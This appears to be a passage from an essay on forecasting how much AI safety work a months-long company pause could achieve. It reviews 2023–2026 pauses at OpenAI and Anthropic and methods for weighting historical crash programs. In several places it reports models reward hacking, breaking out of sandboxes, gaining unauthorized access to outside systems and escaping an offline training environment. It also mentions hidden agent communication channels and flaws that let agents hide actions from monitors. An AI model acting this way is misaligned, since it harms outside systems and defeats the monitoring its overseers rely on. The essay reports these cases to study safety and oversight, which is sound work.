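The window is much longer if it starts at the threefold speedup than if it starts at the pause. Suppose the pause comes eight months after the speedup, and the company has a six-month lead when it pauses. The roadmap advises using most of that lead but keeping some for after the handoff, when the AIs will still have to deal with less careful competitors. If the company keeps one month, the pause lasts five, so the safety effort has 13 months counted from the speedup but five counted from the pause.

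Either start is reasonable if the forecaster treats the historical cases the same way. Someone who uses the pause should count the previous eight months as a head start and compare the five months with the Manhattan Project after September 1942. Someone who uses the threefold speedup should also date the Manhattan Project from an earlier point, such as January 1942 or even 1939. Comparing 13 months of AI safety work with Warp Speed's seven months would mix an early start with a late one.

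Outsiders may find these boundaries hard to observe. A company could pass the threefold mark without measuring it. One of the roadmap's contributors gave an 80 percent range of 5 to 100 times for the speedup of AI research at the point where the pause should begin, which is too wide to identify a month. The roadmap also predicts that many companies would never make a deliberate handoff. They would keep improving their systems until people could no longer follow what was happening and the AIs were in charge by default. The window would then have no recorded end, which would make it easy to redate later.

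How far ahead or behind a rival is must also be estimated. Conant thought the Germans were up to a year ahead, when in fact they were about to give up on building a bomb. An AI company could similarly overestimate its rival and rush, or underestimate it and pause for longer than its lead allows.

A handoff ends the window but doesn't prove that the safety work succeeded. The company might hand control to AIs that only appear trustworthy, and a forecaster who scored every handoff as a success would misclassify this worst possible failure. The date of the handoff and the judgment of whether it succeeded need separate entries, and the judgment may have to be left open for years.

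### A rule to fix in advance

A forecaster can prevent most of these problems by writing the dating rule down before looking up any results. The following version works for the four programs above and for an AI pause:

1. Start the clock at the later of two dates: when a sponsor able to pay for the work sets the goal, and when a person or organization gets the authority to pursue it as a priority.
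2. Stop it when a real test or an independent judge first shows that the result works. Record the date of use at scale separately.
3. If the sponsor withdraws, or cuts the work to a level that can't reach the goal, record that date as an abandonment.
4. Record the head start in its own column, counted from the discovery that made the goal conceivable.
5. Choose the length of time to be tested, such as nine months, and apply it to every case.

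The first rule uses the later date because many goals are set long before anybody has the power to pursue them. Roosevelt approved a bomb in January 1942, but on Norris's reading nobody could pursue it at full speed until Groves arrived in September. NASA already existed when Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, so Apollo's window starts with his speech. Warp Speed got its goal and its leaders on the same day. Applying the rule still takes some judgment, since an Army colonel had headed the Manhattan District for a few weeks before Groves, and starting with him would add a month to the total. On a strict reading, Germany's window never started, because the army never made the work a priority.

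Under the same rule, an AI company's window starts when its leadership commits its lead to safety work and puts someone in charge of using that lead. Earlier safety research counts as a head start. If the company never makes that commitment, the case is a non-start, even if the company has published plans.

Ideally, one person would date the cases and another would score them, so that neither could adjust the dates to fit the outcome. The forecaster should then repeat the calculation with the next most defensible dates. One of these four programs succeeded within nine months, but that count falls to zero if Warp Speed's window starts with the release of the virus's genome or ends with the delivery of 300 million doses.

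## AI safety periods already proposed or tried

AI companies have interrupted their work for safety reasons several times, and campaigners have asked for longer interruptions. These cases resemble crunch time more than any wartime program does, since they involve the same companies and some of the same technical problems. But most of the interruptions were short, and most of the evidence about them comes from the companies themselves.

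### A six-month pause that never began

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

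No leading laboratory agreed to pause and no government stepped in, so the case is a non-start. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. But no company released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 during the six months of the proposed pause, so someone reconstructing events later from release dates alone might think the pause had taken place. The voluntary safety commitments that the leading companies made at the White House in July 2023 fell well short of audited rules.

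Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He argues that the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about aligning later systems. This is a fair objection to a pause for experiments, but a weaker one to the pause in the letter, because companies could have written rules and appointed auditors without learning anything new from the models.

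### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run that system on a very large scale. This approach was a forerunner of Cotra's plan for crunch time. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

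That promise covered only the computing power OpenAI already had, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company added more. If the total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 percent of the total three years later. The team apparently didn't receive even the original amount. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune magazine reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had turned down the team's requests for far less than 20 percent. No outsider audited the allocation, so the evidence is what people who knew the team have said.

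OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after both leaders had left, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. The team had lasted ten months, about a fifth of the planned time. Its best-known paper, from December 2023, tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the best version performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The method worked much less well for training models to judge which answers people prefer, and the researchers presented it as a first step. They released code, so outsiders could check this result, though not the computing budget.

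OpenAI's Superalignment team ran a month longer than a nine-month window without reaching its four-year goal. Since nobody expected it to finish in nine months, this is weak evidence about how hard alignment is. It is better evidence about commitment, because OpenAI had publicly named the leaders, set the deadline and promised the resources, and still ended the team within a year.

### Anthropic's overhaul in the spring of 2026

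Anthropic carried out a longer effort than any of the pauses that later made the news. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes how the company had been creating training environments faster than it could check them. The environments were for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A badly built environment lets the model collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

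In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults, and returned them to use only after repairing them. During the review, staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

That month the company also made security its first priority, ahead of research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers out of training, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and only Anthropic judged whether it had met them. Most teams had passed by early summer, so the effort took two or three months, within the range of Greenblatt's plan C.

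The effort also left a serious gap. In July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during tests in another organization's environment. Anthropic acknowledges that its spring work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A forecaster would therefore count the effort as a success if judging it by its exit criteria, but as a failure if judging it by whether it secured every place the models were running.

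Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments it knew were open to cheating, to find out what its checks on environments might have prevented. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the isolated space meant to contain it, and to attack simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. None of the company's public models behaved as badly in the same simulations.

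This is good evidence that training in flawed environments can give a model dangerous habits, but weaker evidence about the value of one month's repairs. Without the freeze, Anthropic would have trained on a mixture in which perhaps one environment in ten was flawed, and the experiment didn't include a model trained on such a mixture.

### The pauses of August 2026

By the summer, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during security tests. On August 7, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its next model, Astra, because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason.

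OpenAI disclosed a broader pause on August 18. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had used the time to strengthen and attack its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

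OpenAI's new monitoring was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert indicated a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covered. A company that extended such monitoring to all its AI safety researchers would therefore get less research from the same computers.

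OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reported that the largest run had restarted on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the start date of the two-week pause, so a forecaster can't apply a strict dating rule to it.

OpenAI also reported an improvement in behavior. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and it credits the improvement to several long-running lines of alignment work. Most of that work must have been done before the two-week pause, so the pause can't account for much of the improvement.

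Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. Meanwhile, it built an automatic detector for models that try to probe or escape their environment. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments still needed a manual review or a better detector. Anthropic also temporarily stopped outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and planned an independent review of the incidents with METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* called the interruptions at both companies substantial but far from a full pause, since each company had stopped only the parts of its work that it couldn't trust.

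### OpenAI's eleven days in September

On September 20, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted, an OpenAI model in training found a way out of an environment that was supposed to be offline, so the August repairs had left at least one important security gap. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and better monitoring may have caught an escape that the company would have missed earlier in the year.

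OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until October 1, a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The agents found unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines, and hidden channels that agents could use to communicate. They also found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired its systems and made such attacks part of the safety case, the documented argument that a training run can go ahead securely.

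This is the best evidence so far that a very short period can produce useful safety work. Agents attacking a computer system can usually tell at once whether they have succeeded, so they can make many attempts in 11 days. That fits Cotra's view that AI will help most where people can check results quickly. But OpenAI had built some of the protection, the offline environment that the model escaped from, before the pause.

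Outsiders checked only part of OpenAI's security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a separate pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

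A count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain, but two independent searches can provide an estimate. Suppose a company's agents find 40 flaws, outside reviewers find 10 in the same system, and 5 of those 10 are also on the company's list. The company has found half of the reviewers' flaws, so it has probably found about half of all flaws:

total flaws ≈ 40 × 10 / 5 = 80

The two searches have found 45 different flaws between them, which leaves about 35 that nobody has seen. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy flaws. Like Wald's calculation, this method uses the pattern in what people found to estimate what is missing. To use it, a company and its reviewers would have to search the same system at about the same time and compare their lists.

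By November OpenAI had also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on isolation and security during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Its pauses had improved the containment of models whose alignment was still in doubt.

### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei asked for much more time in his September essay. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could no longer keep pace. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels and they spent that time on alignment. He set no start date and did not ask companies to halt training. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating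 limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to giving evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI followed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, welcomed both commitments but reported that evaluators were getting less access than the companies had promised, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

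On November 30 Amodei published a sequel, which Lotz (2026) covered for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was meant mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that no incident prompted it. He considers six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

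Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic might extend the delay in January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to make later models more capable, though safety and security researchers could use the model during that time. Amodei wanted a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days after large advances.

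These measures fall far short of an extra year. Six weeks is about 12 percent of a year. If every waiting period delayed progress by its full length, adding a year would take 26 waits of 14 days, or four to six of the proposed legal waits. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since a company can prepare its next model in other ways while it waits.

Even one or two years may be too little. Writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He and Amodei disagree about how close researchers are to aligning superintelligent systems, a question none of the completed pauses tested.

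### How selection affects the list

The table covers the main cases as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Period | Start | Planned length | Actual length | When announced | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter's pause | Proposed March 2023 | At least 6 months | None | In advance | Nothing to check |
| Superalignment | July 2023 | 4 years | 10 months | At the start | Published research only |
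| Anthropic's freeze on environments | April 2026 | Not given | About 1 month | Afterward | None reported |
| Anthropic's security effort | April 2026 | Until teams met exit criteria | 2 to 3 months for most teams | Afterward | None reported |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Summer 2026, date not given | Not given | 2 weeks | Afterward | None reported |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Summer 2026, date not given | Until safeguards were ready | Ended August 28 | During the hold | None reported |
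| Anthropic's pause of risky environments | Summer 2026, date not given | Until safeguards were ready | Several weeks | After most training resumed | METR review of the incidents planned |
| OpenAI's September pause | September 20, 2026 | Until safeguards were ready | 11 days | Within days | Fixes from a separate review not verified |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Unfinished | During the delay | None reported |

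The timing of the announcement matters because a company that waits until a pause is over can decide whether to mention it. All four periods that became public afterward had largely ended on the company's own terms. If another company had started a similar period and dropped it when a rival released a new model, it would have had little reason to tell anyone. The listing formula could correct for this if outsiders knew how many such periods companies had started, but only the companies have that information.

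Companies also choose when to disclose a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own risky environments for several weeks and had already resumed most training. Its pause was therefore almost certainly under way when the article appeared. Anthropic may have meant only that it didn't need as broad a pause, but a reader at the time would have counted one paused company instead of two.

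*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the critical blog Tech Trenches, makes a similar complaint about the pretraining delay. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that training starts. It also says that Anthropic told investors in an October filing about a delay of more than a month, before presenting the delay to the public as an act of safety leadership. The blogger nevertheless believes that a delay took place, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

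The companies have also published embarrassing details, including the gaps in Anthropic's spring work and OpenAI's second escape, so there is no particular reason to think their accounts are false. The larger danger is what they leave out, and embedded evaluators could help by recording every safety period when it begins, along with its goal and the conditions for ending it, as a clerk opened a file for each wartime research contract.

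Even a complete record would be hard to score. Most of the 2026 pauses were to last until the company was satisfied with its safeguards, so they had no deadline to miss. That rule is reasonable, because a fixed date could force a company to restart before the work is done, but it means a restart shows only that the company thought it had done enough. A forecaster needs a test that doesn't depend on the company's opinion, such as whether outside attackers can still get in, or whether a similar incident follows within six months, as one did after OpenAI's August pause.

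### From weeks to months

The 2026 pauses are evidence that a safety effort can get started. Two of the leading companies interrupted valuable training without a law requiring it, despite Cotra's worry that companies would never shift their resources to safety. The pauses mostly followed an alarming incident and were limited in scale. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers in the spring, and both companies continued to release products. Cotra's plan requires companies to put most of their AI labor into safety, and neither did.

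The pauses also didn't show whether a company would give up much of its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed in August, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. A company that stopped for nine months while its rivals continued would face much stronger pressure to restart, and its leaders might resume early.

The record is less helpful on what researchers would achieve in that time. Repairs usually get harder once people have fixed the obvious faults, so multiplying the output of an 11-day pause by 25 would probably overstate the output of nine months. In addition, most of the completed work was security and quality control, for which engineers already had methods. A forecaster can reasonably expect several months of similar work to produce better containment, better monitoring and fewer faulty training environments.

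Alignment research is a different task, and Superalignment is the only case here that made it the main goal. The team worked for ten months, apparently without the computing power OpenAI had promised, and had much weaker AI systems to help it than researchers have now. Its results therefore can't show what a fully supported team could do with today's models.

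## Weighting the cases, with a worked estimate

After adding the missing failures and dating every case, a forecaster still has to turn the cases into a number. The simplest way is to weight every case equally, but most forecasters will want to give the closest matches more weight. Researchers have tested several ways of forecasting from past cases, though mostly on problems with far better precedents than AI safety has.

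### Tests of forecasting from past cases

People who forecast by analogy often reason from the first similar case they think of. Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a stricter procedure in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Each expert lists similar past cases, rates their similarity to the new case, and matches each past outcome to one of the new case's possible outcomes. An administrator then works out the forecast from these answers, which makes it harder for experts to bend the result toward what they already believed.

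The experts predicted the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Those who relied on unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, and structured analogies raised this to 46 percent. Collaboration did not help, but among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 percent of forecasts were right.

The 60 percent figure warrants some caution. Relevant experience was not randomly assigned, so the experts who had it may have been better forecasters anyway. Nobody has direct experience of aligning a superintelligent system, so AI forecasters can't meet the condition associated with the best results.

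Experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study by Green and Armstrong in which experts were right in 28 percent of their 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41 percent of their 35 low-confidence ones. Random guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time, according to Innovations Report's article of the same title. A forecaster therefore shouldn't give an analogy extra weight just because an expert is confident in it.

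Later tests showed smaller gains from analogies and larger ones from group discussion. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2015), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events*, studied forecasts of events such as conflicts and epidemics. Compared with unaided judgment, structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 percent, the Delphi method by 22.3 percent, and face-to-face groups by 40.6 percent. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *Superforecasting reality check*, also found that extra training in structured analogies improved forecasts.

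Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues (2022) ran the test closest to crash programs, in *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. They gave business students a disguised description of a real European space mission and asked how much of its five scientific objectives it would achieve. The students chose among five ranges, so a random guess had a 20 percent chance of being right. Unaided students were right 23 percent of the time, students using a simplified form of structured analogies 27 percent, and discussion groups 57 percent.

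These differences are hard to interpret. The unaided task took five minutes and the analogies task fifteen, while the groups had two hours to forecast, with internet access. All the participants came from the same class and did the tasks in that order over about a week, so they had more time to think about the mission before each new task. The 57 percent is four groups out of seven, although Litsiou and colleagues describe forming eight. With about 50 students, the gap between 23 and 27 percent could easily be luck. Litsiou and colleagues also cite a 2018 review in which structured analogies reduced error by an average of 40 percent over ten comparisons, but Armstrong and Green, who invented the method, wrote that review.

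In a study of private-equity investments, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that a large set of cases worked better than a few familiar ones (*Robust analogizing and the outside view*). McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise. A private-equity team planned an investment step by step and expected a median return of about 50 percent. The team then compared it with similar investments and found that the closest ones had returned less than half that. The investment was still running, so the exercise showed that the team's beliefs were inconsistent but not which figure was right.

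In their second test, Lovallo and colleagues forecast film revenues more accurately than regression models did by weighting past films by similarity. Lovallo explains the method in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*. For each new film, the researchers chose about 40 others by genre, actors and story line. Volunteers who had seen only a poster and a short description rated how similar the films were. Adding these ratings to standard predictors such as budget gave an average error of 25 percent, while a studio head told Lovallo that his own forecasts were off by about 100 percent. Lovallo called the 25 percent figure a residual error, which can understate the error on films outside the data.

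In its simplest form, a similarity-weighted forecast is an average in which closer cases count for more. Suppose three past films earned $100 million, $60 million and $20 million, and viewers rate their similarity to a new film at 8, 5 and 2. The forecast is

(8 × 100 + 5 × 60 + 2 × 20) / (8 + 5 + 2) = $76 million

An unweighted average would give $60 million. The same formula works for crash programs if each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0. But film forecasters can choose from many similar films with known revenues, while AI safety has no close precedent.

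### Reference class forecasting

Governments have used past cases most systematically when predicting the cost of roads and railways. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: choose a set of similar past projects, find the distribution of their results, and place the new project in that distribution. The set has to be broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project.

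Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. He used data from 172 road projects, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridges and tunnels to calculate how much planners should add to a budget. A rail planner should add 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance.

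The method was first used in practice on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added an allowance of about 25 percent, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament applied the new figures and estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80 percent chance. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because the line had not yet been built.

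These reference classes contained only completed projects. They are reasonable for estimating the final cost of a railway that will certainly open, but they can't show how often planners abandon a project. Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that includes the abandoned cases. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to need another 18 to 30 months. A colleague who knew of similar teams then recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. On that record, the chance of finishing within 30 months was close to zero. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

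Flyvbjerg concedes that past cases may not predict extreme outcomes and that comparable projects are harder to choose when the technology is unfamiliar. Both limits apply to AI. He also distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate misrepresentation, and thinks a better method does little to prevent misrepresentation unless someone holds forecasters accountable. The studio head turned down Lovallo's offer of better forecasts because he didn't want evidence that he should have picked different films. An AI company that wants to keep training its models may have a similar reason to prefer an optimistic estimate of what its safety team can do.

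### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many reference classes, which can have very different base rates. A nine-month alignment program at an AI company would be a crash program, a software project, a private venture and a search for an idea that nobody has had yet. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the difficulty arises whether probability is defined as a frequency or as a degree of belief. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about a case should determine that belief. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) follows Hájek in treating this as the real obstacle to giving a probability for a single case.

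*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone predicting many individual probabilities at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer can use thousands of later claims to test how it groups drivers, but an AI safety forecaster may get only one crunch time, and one outcome can't show which of several probabilities was right.

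The choice of reference class can change an estimate more than a thousandfold. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for estimating the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, including the arrival of more intelligent species, earlier inventions that people found threatening, and consumer products with serious defects. The starting estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combined and interpreted the classes.

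Even within one class, the method of averaging mattered a lot. For the share of species that die out when a much more intelligent one appears, the same data gave a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69 percent and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524 percent, which differ by a factor of about 13. A geometric mean multiplies the values together and takes a root, so very small values pull it down much further than they pull down an arithmetic mean. Freitas-Groff also gave some classes less weight by intuition.

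Critics call such exercises "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep citing a class that favors its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which classes a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That is a good reason to publish several estimates with the choices behind them, but it doesn't establish which estimate is correct.

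### Criteria to set before looking at outcomes

Weights chosen after the results are known can produce almost any answer. Lovallo's advice is that everyone on a team, including its most senior decision maker, should agree on the cases before seeing what they imply. The same should go for the weights. Five criteria seem most relevant to an AI safety effort lasting months:

| Criterion | What would make a past program a close match |
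|---|---|
| Length of the window | Sponsors wanted a result within about a year |
| Head start | Staff and equipment were in place, but the central problem was unsolved |
| Checking success | People could not easily tell whether a solution worked |
| Parallel work | Many teams could try different ideas at the same time |
| Source of the deadline | A rival or another outside threat set it, so the sponsor could not extend it |

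The length of the window matters because people who have only months use existing buildings and staff and choose methods they can test quickly. A program planned for eight years can train people and replace a failed design, so its total output is a poor guide to what it could have done in one year.

A program's long head start makes it more relevant only if that head start resembles the one AI researchers would have. They would begin crunch time with trained colleagues, large computers and years of published work, but possibly without a method that works on superintelligent systems. A program that started with a working prototype would match in staff and equipment, but not in how much of the problem was already solved.

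Extra labor speeds up a program more when teams can work in parallel than when each step depends on the result of the last. Forty laboratories can try forty reactions in a day, but adding engineers doesn't make concrete set faster. If AI systems do most of the research, a company could run thousands of copies at once, so programs that were free to pursue many ideas at the same time are the better comparison.

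Congress can give a late space program another year, but an AI company whose competitor is catching up may not be able to get more time. A pandemic is a reasonable substitute for a rival because its course doesn't depend on the sponsor's budget, although a virus, unlike a rival, can't respond to what the sponsor does.

Whoever sets the weights could work only from a description of each program as it stood on the day it was authorized, so that outcomes don't affect the weights. This works well for obscure programs, but nearly everybody knows that Apollo reached the Moon. For famous cases, the best protection is to publish the scoring rule first and let other people apply it.

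### Why checking matters most for alignment

People at the Trinity test could see at once that the bomb had worked. A vaccine trial takes months, but it ends with a count of infections. In both cases the sponsor gets an answer that doesn't depend on the opinion of the people who did the work.

Alignment researchers may not get such an answer. They want to know how an AI system will behave when it is more capable than its overseers, when it has real power, and perhaps when it believes nobody is watching. A system that can recognize a test could behave well during it and differently afterward. Researchers can look for other evidence, such as signs of deception in the system's internal workings, but they then need to know how reliable it is.

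Poor checks also slow the research. A team that can't tell a good method from a bad one may work for months on improving the wrong one. The wartime penicillin chemists had a mild version of this problem. Traces of real penicillin encouraged work based on the wrong structure, but the chemists could at least establish that the substance was penicillin.

Slow tests also use up time researchers need to develop a method. If a 12-month effort ends with a four-month test, they have eight months to develop what they will test. A test that takes longer than the whole program can't guide it, however clear its result.

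Crash programs with clear tests are reasonable evidence about computer security, where people can check repairs quickly. Using them as evidence about alignment assumes that researchers will find a comparably good test.

### A worked estimate

The estimate below measures how often a crash program met its stated goal within 12 months of full authorization. A program that missed an earlier deadline set by its sponsors counts as a failure, because in an emergency a late result may be useless. The set has eight programs. The weights are illustrative, and whoever assigned them knew the outcomes.

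| Program | Result | Met the test? | Weight | Main reasons for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed | Vaccine authorized after 7 months | Yes | 1.0 | Months-long, parallel, outside deadline |
| RADx | 22 companies with manufacturing contracts in about 6 months | Yes | 1.0 | Months-long, many teams, quick tests |
| Manhattan Project | First bomb test after 34 months | No | 0.5 | Feared rival and parallel methods, but years of construction |
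| German uranium program | No bomb | No | 0.3 | Feared rival, but little money and no full commitment |
| Apollo | Moon landing after 98 months | No | 0.2 | Planned to take years |
| Penicillin synthesis | No practical method after about 2 years | No | 0.8 | Parallel laboratory work with a missing idea |
| HIV vaccine | None licensed after decades | No | 0.5 | Missing idea, but very slow trials |
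| UK ventilators | 30,000 machines about 5 weeks late | No | 0.7 | Months-long, but mostly manufacturing |

If every program counts equally, two of eight succeeded, or 25 percent. With weights, let w be a program's weight and y its result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The estimate is then

Σwy / Σw = (1.0 + 1.0) / 5.0 = 40 percent

The estimate rises because the two successes have an average weight of 1.0 and the six failures an average weight of 0.5. The unweighted odds are one success to three failures. Weighting successes twice as heavily as failures doubles the odds to two to three, a success rate of 40 percent. A listing ratio of 2 would have the same effect, so careless weights can bring back the bias that adding the failures was meant to remove.

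Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in the set. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted, independent cases that would carry as much information as the weighted set. If the programs are independent, a common formula for it is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 5.0² / 3.76 ≈ 6.6

Eight equal weights would give an effective sample size of 8, and putting all the weight on one program would give 1. The weights used here therefore reduce the effective sample by about one and a half cases. A rough 95 percent interval around the 40 percent estimate is about 3 to 77 percent. A standard interval for the unweighted two in eight is about 3 to 65 percent.

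Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the programs are not independent. Warp Speed, RADx and the ventilator program responded to the same pandemic, when governments were unusually willing to spend money and relax procedures. The Manhattan Project, the German program and penicillin synthesis belonged to the same war. One way to deal with this is to average within each emergency first:

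- Second World War: 0 of 3, or 0 percent
- COVID-19 pandemic: 2 of 3, or 67 percent
- Apollo: 0 percent
- HIV vaccine: 0 percent

The average of the four groups is 17 percent. If cases within a group were perfect copies of one another, the effective sample size would be 4. But grouping can give distinct cases too little weight. The Manhattan Project and penicillin synthesis had different staff and technical problems, yet each counts a third as much as Apollo. Grouping the programs into atomic weapons, spaceflight and medicine instead would give 0, 0 and 40 percent, which average 13 percent.

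### What moves the estimate

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Warp Speed all reached their goals, so a forecaster who uses only these three cases and sets no time limit will estimate a 100 percent success rate. Adding a 12-month limit reduces the estimate to 33 percent.

| Cases | No time limit | 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three famous programs | 100% | 33% |
| All eight programs, equal weights | 63% | 25% |

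In the column without a time limit, the ventilator program counts as a success because it eventually supplied the machines. Adding the five less celebrated cases lowers the estimate by 37 points without a time limit, but by only 8 points with one. If the question is what a program can do within months, checking when the famous programs succeeded removes most of the false optimism, even before adding any failures.

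The limit also has to match the time available. Reducing it from 12 months to nine changes nothing in the main table. Reducing it to six excludes Warp Speed, which took almost seven months, so at most one program in eight would pass. Greenblatt's plan C allows two to nine months, so this difference matters.

How to code each result is as debatable as the weights. The main table uses the original deadline for the ventilator program but the later, easier version of the goal for Warp Speed, which is unfair.

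RADx and Germany are doubtful entries too, since a manufacturing contract doesn't put a test into use and the German army never fully authorized a bomb program.

| Coding | Equal weights | Illustrative weights | Grouped by emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 25% | 40% | 17% |
| Ventilators count as a success | 38% | 54% | 25% |
| Warp Speed counts as a failure | 13% | 20% | 8% |
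| RADx counts as a failure | 13% | 20% | 8% |
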